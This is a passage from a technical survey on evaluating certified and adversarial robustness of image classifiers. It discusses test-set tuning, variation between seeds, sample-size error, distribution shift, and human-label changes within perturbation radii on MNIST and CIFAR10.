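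The most thorough remedy is a proof that a separate program can check. A branch-and-bound verifier can record how it split the problem and, for each branch, which combination of constraints gives a positive lower bound on the margin. The checker then confirms that the branches cover every case and recomputes each bound in exact arithmetic. Because the checker does no search, its code can be much shorter and easier to verify than the verifier's. The record can be very large when there are many branches, and the proof accounts for rounding in the network's computations only if the constraints do. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, which so far requires evidence only for counterexamples.

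## Tuning splits, held-out images and random variation

A certified accuracy describes only one network on one set of images, even when it is free of verifier errors. Training the network again with the same method, or testing it on more images of the same kind, will give a slightly different figure. That difference can be larger than the improvement a paper reports over competing methods.

### What researchers tune, and which way it moves the figure

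Researchers usually try several settings and keep the best. If they compare the settings on the same images they later report results for, a setting can score best partly because it happens to suit those images. Whether this makes the reported result too high or too low depends on what they tune.

| What they tune | What they aim for | Effect of tuning on the reported images |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, including the random seed | High accuracy | The figure is too high for new images |
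| Stopping time | High accuracy | The figure is too high for new images |
| Attack settings | Low attacked accuracy | The attack looks stronger than it will be on new images |
| Verifier settings and time limit | High certified accuracy | The verifier looks stronger than it will be on new images |

The accuracy bounds from an attack and a sound verifier stay valid even if both are tuned on the reported images. An adversarial example disproves robustness no matter how it was found, and a proof holds no matter how many settings failed before it. More tuning lowers attacked accuracy and raises certified accuracy, which narrows the range for the true value. The verifier in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* adapts to each image and wrong class by choosing which products of neuron values to constrain, using rules that stay fixed throughout the evaluation.

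Smoothing is an exception, because each certificate has a small chance of being false. If someone certifies an image ten times, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and keeps the largest radius, the chance that this radius is wrong can be up to 0.01.

Tuning the training changes the network itself. The certificates for the test images remain true, but the network will probably be certifiable on a slightly smaller share of new images. Someone proposing a defence also has good reason to tune the training thoroughly and little reason to tune the attack as thoroughly. Well-tuned training and a less well-tuned attack both raise the measured accuracy under attack.

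For UG100, Marro and Lombardi tuned their attacks on the first 250 test images and left those images out of the comparison. Attacks tuned on the same images used to compare them would have looked more accurate than they normally are.

### Which images the certified-training papers used

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced MTL-IBP and CC-IBP in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They state that they trained on all the training images and chose to "directly tune on the evaluation sets", as four earlier papers they cite had done. For MNIST and CIFAR10, the evaluation sets are the official test sets.

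They searched by hand, first for the right order of magnitude and then for the leading digits. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR10, the weight on the interval bound ended up at 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP, a variant that averages the logarithms of the two losses. Exp-IBP was extremely sensitive to this weight at that radius, giving good results only in a narrow range around 0.1.

Mao and colleagues certify on the official test images of MNIST and CIFAR10, although they call them the "validation set". Neither dataset has an official validation set, and Mao and colleagues refer elsewhere to a test set of 10,000 images. Their counts of certified CIFAR10 images also add up to 10,000. The term probably comes from TinyImageNet, which they also cover and where researchers usually report results on the official validation images. Melis and colleagues use the same wording and the same code library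 for AD-CERT, so their figures almost certainly come from the official test images as well.

These images influenced several decisions. Mao and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large weights until performance on the training and "validation" images roughly matched. For SABR and STAPS, they enlarged the box in steps of a tenth of the radius until results stopped improving. Melis and colleagues chose the weight on the interval bound by hand, guided partly by certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR10, they also compared four teacher networks. The resulting students had certified accuracies of 35.21%, 35.60%, 35.61% and 35.84%, and they published the last as AD-CERT's result. They mention no separate tuning split.

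A tuning split would have been feasible. In a separate experiment, De Palma and colleagues held out the last 20% of the CIFAR10 training images, trained on the rest and compared five weights for each of three methods at each radius. To save time, they ran branch and bound on only 100 held-out images, for 15 seconds per wrong class. They compared losses instead of accuracies, which gives more information from so few images because every image's margin affects the loss. The chosen settings gave similar trade-offs on CIFAR10 for all three methods, and De Palma and colleagues describe the results as state of the art for ReLU networks.

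### Robust overfitting and the stopping time

During adversarial training on CIFAR10, accuracy under attack often rises and then falls on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy may still be improving when the decline begins, so it doesn't show when to stop training.

The usual remedy is early stopping: saving the network at regular intervals and keeping the version with the highest accuracy under attack. This makes the stopping time another setting to tune. Suppose the last 20 saved versions are equally robust on new images, but their accuracies on the test images vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing on the test images would overstate the chosen version's accuracy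 by about 0.56 points. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring versions of a network make similar mistakes. Choosing the version on a separate split removes this bias from the test accuracy.

Early stopping is harder for certified training because it requires measuring certified accuracy repeatedly during training, and branch and bound can take days for one network. De Palma and colleagues did no early stopping. Mao and colleagues and Melis and colleagues averaged the network's weights over part of the training run for methods that had no usable measure for choosing a version. A fixed schedule with averaging avoids picking a lucky version, but researchers still have to choose the schedule's length.

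### How much does tuning on the test set add?

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 networks to measure how tuning on the test set affects ordinary accuracy. They note that the practice is common well beyond robustness research. For example, the official example program for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, evaluates the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The code for several well-known image models labels the validation images "test" in its printed output.

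They used five benchmarks: CIFAR10, a one-dimensional variant of MNIST and three language tasks. For each benchmark they took eight network designs and made 30 runs per design. Each run proceeded as follows:

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets. For CIFAR10, these came from a pool of all 60,000 images.
2. Train 30 networks with randomly chosen settings. On CIFAR10 the settings were the learning rate, weight decay, momentum, number of training steps and random seed.
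3. Select the network with the highest validation accuracy and the network with the highest test accuracy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the first from that of the second.

This difference can't be negative, because the second network has the highest test accuracy of all 30, so the interesting question is how large it is. Fregonara and colleagues found it statistically significant on every benchmark but often small compared with other sources of variation, such as the way the data were split. In many cases both rules selected the same network. On CIFAR10, the hardest benchmark to overfit, the advantage of tuning on the test set became statistically clear only after about 15 settings, compared with at most three on the other benchmarks.

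The designs ranked essentially the same when all of them were tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that such results can reasonably be compared with each other if the papers disclose the practice. Comparing a network tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate images is still unfair.

This is good news for certified training, where most of the leading results come from tuning on the test images. But the experiment measured clean accuracy, and its conclusion may not carry over completely. Rankings hold only if the real differences between networks are larger than those due to luck with the images. Fregonara and colleagues compared designs as different as ResNet and VGG on CIFAR10, whereas five of the six certified-training methods in CTBENCH lie within 0.30 points of one another at 8/255, close enough for luck to reorder them easily.

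The amount of tuning also varies more between papers. Fregonara and colleagues gave every design 30 trials, Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 per method and setting, and Melis and colleagues describe their tuning as minimal. If all settings were equally good and their results varied independently, the best of 30 would lie about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 300 about 2.9. Thorough tuning also finds settings that really are better, so a method with more trials gains from both chance and better settings.

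Verification is slow, so researchers may compare settings on a small sample of images, where luck has more influence. But certified accuracy can change a lot with the settings, as it did for Exp-IBP, and large real differences make it easier to pick the right setting. The net effect on certified accuracy is unknown.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks with the same settings except for the seed. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

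| L∞ radius | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The same networks had a mean clean accuracy of 99.468%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Luck with the images can't explain the spread in certified accuracy. All ten networks were tested on the same 100 images, and when Le and Cao split these into the first 50 and the next 50, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at above 0.96.

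The standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to only a small difference in distance, because the radius of 0.007 lies on the steepest part of the curve. Between radii 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for each 0.001, so two networks whose certified distances differ by 0.001, a quarter of one step in pixel value, can differ by 30 points in certified accuracy.

Le and Cao also stopped training when a network reached 99.4% accuracy on the test images, so the networks may have trained for different lengths of time. Some of the spread may come from those differences, and some from the verifier's time limit.

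Le and Cao compare their standard deviation with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper is between 2.04 and 9.85 points. Le and Cao argue that gains of this size are unconvincing if the seed alone can change certified accuracy by 28.9 points.

One objection is that their networks had ordinary training, whereas those papers train or design networks to be certifiable. Repeated runs by Mao and colleagues largely support it. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy on MNIST was 0.03 to 0.10 points at radius 0.1 and 0.05 to 0.21 points at radius 0.3. Even the largest is less than a hundredth of 28.9. Mao and colleagues trained their networks for radius 0.1 on perturbations of up to 0.2, so few images are likely to lie about 0.1 from the decision boundary, and small shifts of the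 boundary hardly matter.

The seed matters more on CIFAR10. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for all the certified accuracies in their main results. The table compares these with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Method | 2/255, main result (%) | 2/255, three seeds (%) | 8/255, main result (%) | 8/255, three seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
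| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 61.27 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 64.21 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

Gains of several points, like those in Le and Cao's list, are far larger than this variation. The newer methods' lead over IBP at 2/255 also exceeds it. At 8/255, however, STAPS moves from fifth place to first when the ranking uses three seeds instead of one, and the top five methods are too close to separate.

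The main result is above the three-seed mean in 9 of the 12 cases in the table, and in 10 of the 12 on MNIST. If the fixed seed were no luckier than any other, a split as uneven as 19 out of 24 would occur about 0.3% of the time, assuming the cases were independent. A likely reason is that Mao and colleagues chose the settings that worked best with that seed. On average, the main result exceeds the mean by about 0.27 points at 2/255, 0.18 at 8/255 and 0.04 on MNIST. These figures measure only luck with the seed, not luck with the images, because the repeated runs used the same settings and the same test set.

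Some small improvements are within the variation between repeated runs. For example, IBP gained 0.54 points at 2/255 from the penalty on large weights, but the standard deviation between seeds is 0.68. Random variation also tends to inflate the results in earlier papers that report the best of three runs. On average, the best of three is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.3 points for a method that varies as much as MTL-IBP does at 2/255.

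Three runs are also too few to measure the variation itself. Melis and colleagues repeated MTL-IBP at 8/255 and got a standard deviation of 0.90 points, five times the 0.18 in the table. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. AD-CERT averaged 35.78%, close to its published 35.84%, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

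Variation between seeds is a problem mainly for the claim that one training method is better than another. It matters less to somebody who wants to use one particular network, because a certificate applies only to the network it was computed for. It is reasonable to train ten networks, choose the best on a separate split and use it. Le and Cao's MNIST networks suggest that the chosen network would stay ahead on other images. This may not hold for every dataset, since the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31 on photographs of the surface of Mars.

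### How many images are enough?

If a network is certifiable on a share $p$ of all images of a certain kind, the share in a random sample of $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a certified accuracy of 65%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 55.7–74.3% |
| 200 | 3.4 | 58.4–71.6% |
| 500 | 2.1 | 60.8–69.2% |
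| 1,000 | 1.5 | 62.0–68.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 64.1–65.9% |

These standard errors describe how far the result on a sample of test images may be from the result on all 10,000, or on new images of the same kind. If the claim is about new images, the error remains even when the full test set is used. The formula also assumes a random sample, so it doesn't include the bias from using the first 100 or 1,000 images in the file, which may be easier than the rest, as they are on MNIST.

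Papers on smoothing often use small samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images, so their result at an L2 radius of 1.0 has a standard error of 2.2 points. Their lead over the best earlier method is about three times that error, but the earlier result also has a standard error.

AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 0.48 points at 2/255, or 48 images out of 10,000. That is as large as the standard error of a single result. If the two results came from separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of their difference would be 0.67 points, and a lead of 0.48 would be very weak evidence that AD-CERT is better.

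The verification run also adds a little variation. Melis and colleagues list AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 as 65.08% in one table and 65.20% in another. The clean accuracy is 79.21% in both, so this is probably the same network verified twice. The difference is 12 images, a quarter of AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST.

### Comparing two networks on the same images

The calculation for separate samples is too pessimistic, because both methods were tested on the same images. Images that are certified for both networks, or for neither, don't affect the difference between them. If $b$ images are certified only for the first network and $c$ only for the second, the difference in certified accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

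$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Mao and colleagues, for example, trained a five-layer and a seven-layer network with IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3. Of the 10,000 test images, 771 were not certified for the smaller network and 620 were not certified for the larger one, with 526 images in both groups. So 245 images were certified only for the larger network and 94 only for the smaller one. The larger network's certified accuracy is 1.51 points higher, with a standard error of 0.18 points when the results are paired by image. Treating the two results as independent would double the standard error to 0.36 points.

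The 48-image difference between AD-CERT and CC-DIST is statistically clear at the usual 95% level only if fewer than about 600 images are certified for just one of the two. The counts that Mao and colleagues published for their own six CIFAR10 networks at 2/255 give a rough idea of how many such images to expect. An image certified for $k$ of the six networks is certified for only one network in $k(6-k)$ of the 15 possible pairs. Adding this up over all images and dividing by 15 gives an average of about 1,500 such images per pair.

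With 1,500 such images, the paired standard error would be 0.39 points, and AD-CERT's lead would be about 1.2 standard errors. That is stronger evidence than the comparison with separate samples provides, but it is still inconclusive. AD-CERT and CC-DIST are similar methods, so they may agree on more images than the average pair of methods does.

Comparing two methods on the same images removes much of the random variation due to the choice of images, but it doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. If both methods vary between seeds as much as MTL-IBP does at 2/255, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.52 points from the seeds alone. Reducing that to 0.2 points would take about seven runs per method. Melis and colleagues needed about three days to verify one AD-CERT network at 2/255, so verifying 14 networks one after another would take around six weeks.

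The paired comparison needs no new training. Authors would only have to publish which test images their verifier certified, and anyone could then count the images certified for one network but not the other. Where authors have released their networks, as Mao and colleagues have, others can produce these lists by running a verifier.

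## Changes in the images and in the perturbations allowed

A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image, which almost never includes another photograph of the same object. Under L∞, two different pictures are usually far apart because some pixel is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other. Ding, Lui and colleagues point out in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) that the L∞ distance between two images in a dataset is always very close to 1, while the usual radii go no higher than 0.3. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore only an estimate for new images, and the sampling errors in the previous section apply only if those images come from the same source as the test set.

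Certificates do carry over to very small shifts. Suppose every new image lies within $\delta$ of an image from the original source that has the same label. A certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ for the original image then still guarantees a radius of $\varepsilon-\delta$ around the new one. If the images move by $\delta$ only on average, at most a share $\delta/\varepsilon$ of them can have moved by more than $\varepsilon$, so

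$$\text{accuracy on the new images}\;\ge\;\text{certified accuracy at }\varepsilon\;-\;\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

AD-CERT certifies 65.08% of CIFAR10 images at 2/255. If this test figure holds exactly for the original source, its accuracy would still be at least 55% after an average shift of 0.2/255. Ordinary differences between photographs are much larger than this shift. Gamma correction, a standard way to adjust exposure, replaces each pixel value $x$ with $x^\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.8$, which brightens the picture slightly, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 0.574, a change more than twice as large as 8/255.

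### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR10 images while keeping the pictures recognisable. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, so the differences in results can't come from testing networks on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Smoothing makes the MNIST digits less black and white. It averages each pixel with its neighbours in a small square and keeps the larger of the average and the original value. Strokes stay bright, but their edges fade out gradually. Binarising the images rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

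On CIFAR10 they used saturation, which pushes values away from mid-grey:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

Level $p=2$ leaves pixel values unchanged. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at $p=4$ and 0.91 at $p=16$, and at infinite $p$ every value becomes 0 or 1. The table shows accuracies in percent. The attack is PGD at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10.

| Version | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
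|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5×5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8×8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR10, level 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR10, level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR10, level 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR10, infinite level | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

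The strongest smoothing lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary networks by 0.3 points and their accuracy under attack by 12 points. Saturation to level 8 lowered their clean accuracy by 1.7 points but raised their accuracy under attack by almost 35 points. At the infinite saturation level, the adversarially trained network's prediction did not change under attack on 99.2% of images, so nearly all its errors were ones it also made without an attack.

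PGD gives only upper bounds, but certificates show a similar gap on MNIST. Ding and colleagues used an early certified training method by Wong and Kolter, with a radius of 0.3, and certified 97.00% of the binarised digits and 62.30% of the originals. Rounding the pixels raised certified accuracy by almost 35 points, more than any improvement in training reported for MNIST in the previous sections.

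A dataset can also be harder to classify but easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, adversarial training gave 81.2% accuracy on clean images and 65.3% under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the same pictures to black-and-white outlines, the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but adversarially trained networks reached 86.6% under attack.

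### Why black-and-white pixels help

On binarised digits, an attacker at radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and bring a white one no lower than 0.7. A network that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5, therefore recovers the original image exactly. Its robust accuracy on these digits equals its clean accuracy at every radius below 0.5.

The original digits have some grey pixels along the edges of strokes, and those between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold. Smoothing adds more grey pixels. Photographs have intermediate values throughout. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image were spread evenly, a change of 8/255 could push about 190 of them across the threshold. Rounding also discards much of what distinguishes the classes, so clean accuracy falls from 95.0% to 80.3%.

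Saturating photographs before classifying them would not reproduce the gains in the table, because in these experiments the attacker changes the image after saturation. An attacker who changed the photograph before saturation could move a pixel value from 0.49 to 0.51, and full saturation would turn this into a change from 0 to 1.

Ding and colleagues also give a more general reason why robustness can depend on how a dataset represents its images. Recoding the images reversibly loses no information, so it doesn't change the best possible clean accuracy, but it can change the distances between classes. In their example, images have 784 independent pixels, each with a random value between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. If the label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5, the attacker can change the label on 20% of images. This rises to at least 97% if the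 label depends on the average pixel instead, because many small changes add up. Both tasks allow perfect clean accuracy, and a reversible recoding turns one into the other.

Ding and colleagues found that neither the limits on pixel values nor the distance between classes explains the experimental results. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting PGD exceed the valid range lowered accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR10 only from 79.7% to 79.4%. Saturation could also increase robustness by moving the classes further apart, and greater distance did tend to go with greater robustness. But when they reduced the contrast of the original MNIST digits until the classes were as close as in the 5×5 smoothed version, accuracy under attack was still 94.9%, compared with 89.6% for the smoothed digits. They leave the cause open. Thresholding accounts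 well for the binarised versions but only partly for those in between.

### Newly collected photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, meant to match the original. CIFAR10 comes from a collection of 80 million small images sorted by search keyword. The researchers worked out which keywords the original images had come from and drew about 2,000 unused images in the same proportions. One researcher selected candidates using the original labelling instructions, another removed unclear images, and they ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

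All 30 classifiers tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 93.0% for the best classifier, from 93.5% to 85.2% for a common 110-layer network, and from 82.0% to 68.9% for an old network. In a line fitted to the results, the new error rate is about 3.5 percentage points plus 1.62 times the old one. The ranking hardly changed, and no classifier moved more than four places. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a follow-up study, also found the ranking almost exactly preserved.

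Recht and colleagues could explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy. The sampling error on 2,000 images is about 1.2 points. Near-copies of training images make the old test set easier by at most one point. Retuning one network for the new images raised its accuracy by 0.6 points, and adding half of the new images to its training data raised it by less. The newest networks lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test images had caused the fall. The rest of the fall probably comes from a slight difference in difficulty that the researchers could not see. For example, if a network misclassifies 2% of easy images and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of hard images from 20% to 40% raises its error rate from 5.6% to 9.2%.

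These figures are clean accuracies of networks that mostly had no defence, so they don't show how robustness changes on new images.

### Attacks on shifted images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy under attack directly on shifted images. For CIFAR10 they used four replacement test sets, including CIFAR-10.1 and a set of drawings and other artistic renderings. They also used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Their attack is about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack, and the accuracies the two attacks gave on the original images differed by an average of 0.16 points.

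The table shows six of the 396 networks trained for L∞ at 8/255, each named by its training method. "Shifted" is the average over the replacement sets and the corruptions, with equal weight. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the share of correctly classified images on which the attack failed. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean, original | Clean, shifted | Attacked, original | Attacked, shifted | Attack failed, original | Attack failed, shifted |
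|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, larger version | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 76 | 58 |
| AS | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 73 | 55 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 69 | 51 |
| HE | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 63 | 48 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 62 | 48 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 52 | 39 |

The BDM network's accuracy under attack fell by 26.3 points, and the fall in its clean accuracy accounts for only about half of that. If the attack had succeeded on the same share of correctly classified images as before, the network's accuracy under attack would have fallen by 13 points, to 57.7%. The other 13 points were lost because the images it still classified correctly were easier to attack. The split is similar for the weakest network in the table.

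Li and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more accuracy under a shift. This is true in percentage points, but those networks also start with higher accuracy under attack. On shifted images, BDM keeps 63% of its original accuracy under attack and FBF keeps 58%, so the more robust network, BDM, loses slightly less in relative terms.

The six networks rank in the same order on shifted images. Across the whole collection, a straight line relating accuracy under attack on the original images to that on shifted images had an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. The fit was worse for the artistic renderings, noise, fog and contrast. The networks that fit the line poorly were mostly strong ones, so rankings are least dependable near the top. HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9.

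Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring robustness after a shift. On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues found no evident relation between clean accuracy on the original images and accuracy under attack on shifted ones. *Accuracy on the Line (2021)* excludes L∞ robustness from its linear trends because ordinary networks have almost no such robustness, however accurate they are.

The same linear fit suggests that a network with perfect robustness on the original CIFAR10 images would reach only 66% on shifted ones. This is weak evidence about future networks because the best network used in the fit reaches about 71% on the original images, so the 66% figure is an extrapolation. Averaging over five strengths of corruption can also hide changes in how networks rank. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think (2023)* reports that one network's advantage over another can disappear when the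 same kind of shift is slightly stronger.

Mao and colleagues tested networks with certified training on corrupted MNIST and CIFAR10 images, without attacking or certifying those images. They divided accuracy on the corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. On MNIST, certified training often raised this ratio above that of ordinary training, but it failed on changes in brightness. It did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to outlines and worse on digits with an added stripe. The ranking by certified accuracy was not strongly related to the ranking on corrupted images, so higher certified accuracy is no reason to expect better results on them.

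### A larger radius or another norm

A network can also fail on the original images if the attacker is allowed different perturbations from those used in training. On MNIST, accuracy can fall abruptly. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks had the following accuracies under PGD.

| Training radius | Attacked at 0.3 (%) | Attacked at 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
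| 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 92 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 90 |

The network trained at 0.3 loses 85 points when the radius grows by 0.1. Thresholding is a likely reason, because training at 0.3 rewards thresholds that a change of 0.3 can't cross but doesn't reward resistance to larger changes.

Changing the norm that limits the perturbation can lower accuracy just as much. An MNIST network trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 had 92% accuracy within that radius, but 0% when the attacker could change any 25 pixels by any amount. A network trained for L2 at radius 2 had 40% accuracy against the 25-pixel attack and 1% against L∞ changes of 0.3. The last result isn't surprising, since L∞ changes of that size can have an L2 length of up to 8.4.

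On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues tried two attacks with other norm limits, L∞ at 12/255 and L2 at 0.5, and four attacks without a norm limit on pixel changes. Of these four, two limit a learned measure of visual similarity, one shifts colours, and one bends the image slightly. The table shows accuracies in percent for networks with different kinds of adversarial training.

| Attacks used in training | L∞, 8/255 | Average of two other norm limits | Average of four other attacks |
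|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 49.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 |
| Visual similarity | 28.6 | 33.1 | 48.4 |
| Bending | 0.1 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| L∞, L2, bending and colour | 39.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 |

Training on visual similarity more than doubles accuracy against the last group of attacks but lowers accuracy at 8/255 by 21 points. Some of that gain arises because two of the four attacks resemble those used in training. Training on four kinds of attack at once gives a compromise, with lower accuracy than L∞ training at 8/255 and lower accuracy than similarity training against the last group.

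Across networks, robustness at one norm or radius predicted robustness at the others fairly well, with an R² above 0.7, but it had almost no relation to robustness against bending or one of the two similarity attacks. Averaged over all six new attacks, the BDM network has 35.8% accuracy, about half its accuracy at 8/255. The HE network, trained with hypersphere embedding, has 46.2%, which raises it from 70th place to third when the ranking combines shifted images and new attacks. An advantage this large could come from gradient masking, so the network should be tested with attacks that don't use gradients.

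### Rotations and shifts

Moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black along the edges of its strokes. The digit looks the same, but the L∞ distance between the two images is close to 1, so no certificate at the usual radii covers the move. A small rotation has the same effect.

Rotations and shifts have only a few parameters, so an evaluator can try a fine grid of them instead of searching among hundreds of pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues did this for an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts an MNIST digit and then adds an L∞ change. At test time they ran 100 steps of PGD from every rotation and shift in their grid. Training against both changes together became harder as the L∞ radius grew, which they had expected because at large radii the combined attack can produce digits that people would read differently.

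### When the true label changes inside the radius

In the human-label experiment from the first section, Tramèr and colleagues made one digit look like another without using any classifier. They shifted, slanted, resized and rotated (by up to 20 degrees) training digits of other classes, and found the one closest to the test digit. They then changed the value of every pixel in the test digit towards that match as far as the radius allowed. For the hand-made versions, one of the researchers edited 50 digits in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

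Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. On 98 of the 100 unaltered digits everyone gave the same label, so careless labelling can't explain why the labels of altered digits changed. The table shows how often networks agreed with the new human label on the automatically altered digits whose label had changed.

| Network | Altered within 0.3 (%) | Altered within 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
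| No defence | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ at 0.3 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 0 | 8 |

Binary-ABS, a defence that first turns pixels black or white, had a reported accuracy of 60% under attack at radius 0.4, measured against the original labels. The percentages in the table are based on only the 21 digits at radius 0.3 and 37 at 0.4 that met the 70% threshold for a changed label, so the differences between the two defences mean little. Both still did clearly worse than the network without a defence.

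The network with 87% certified accuracy at 0.4 kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, including nearly all of those that people now read differently. If the original of such a digit was certified, the certificate guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, which was now wrong.

The same reasoning applies to current certified accuracies. AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of MNIST digits at 0.3, and hand editing changed the label of 26% of digits within that radius. If that share holds for the whole test set, at least 20% of all digits are in both groups, and for each of these the certificate guarantees a wrong answer somewhere within the radius. The 26% comes from 50 digits, so it could easily be 12 points too high or too low, though more skilful editing could only raise it.

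Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test set contains no digits like the altered ones. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so a network can rely on features that work on MNIST but not for reading digits in general. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after L∞ changes of 0.4.

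One solution is to use radii too small to change the true label. This works well for CIFAR10 at the usual radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers and another in which 32/255 was enough to turn one class into another, and both are at least three times that radius. For MNIST, this is a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.3, although the human tests under L∞ covered only 0.3 and 0.4.

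Tramèr and colleagues answer that even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people on the altered digits less often than an undefended network did. This is a fair objection to the training, but it doesn't undermine the certificates, since the altered digits lie well outside those radii. Adding rotations and shifts to the training images improved agreement with people, though networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

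No radius removes the difficulty completely, because pixel distance does not match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the classification task with one labelled example per class, since every new image could take the label of the nearest example. Under L∞, a radius small enough to exclude every change of label also excludes a one-pixel shift that nobody would notice.
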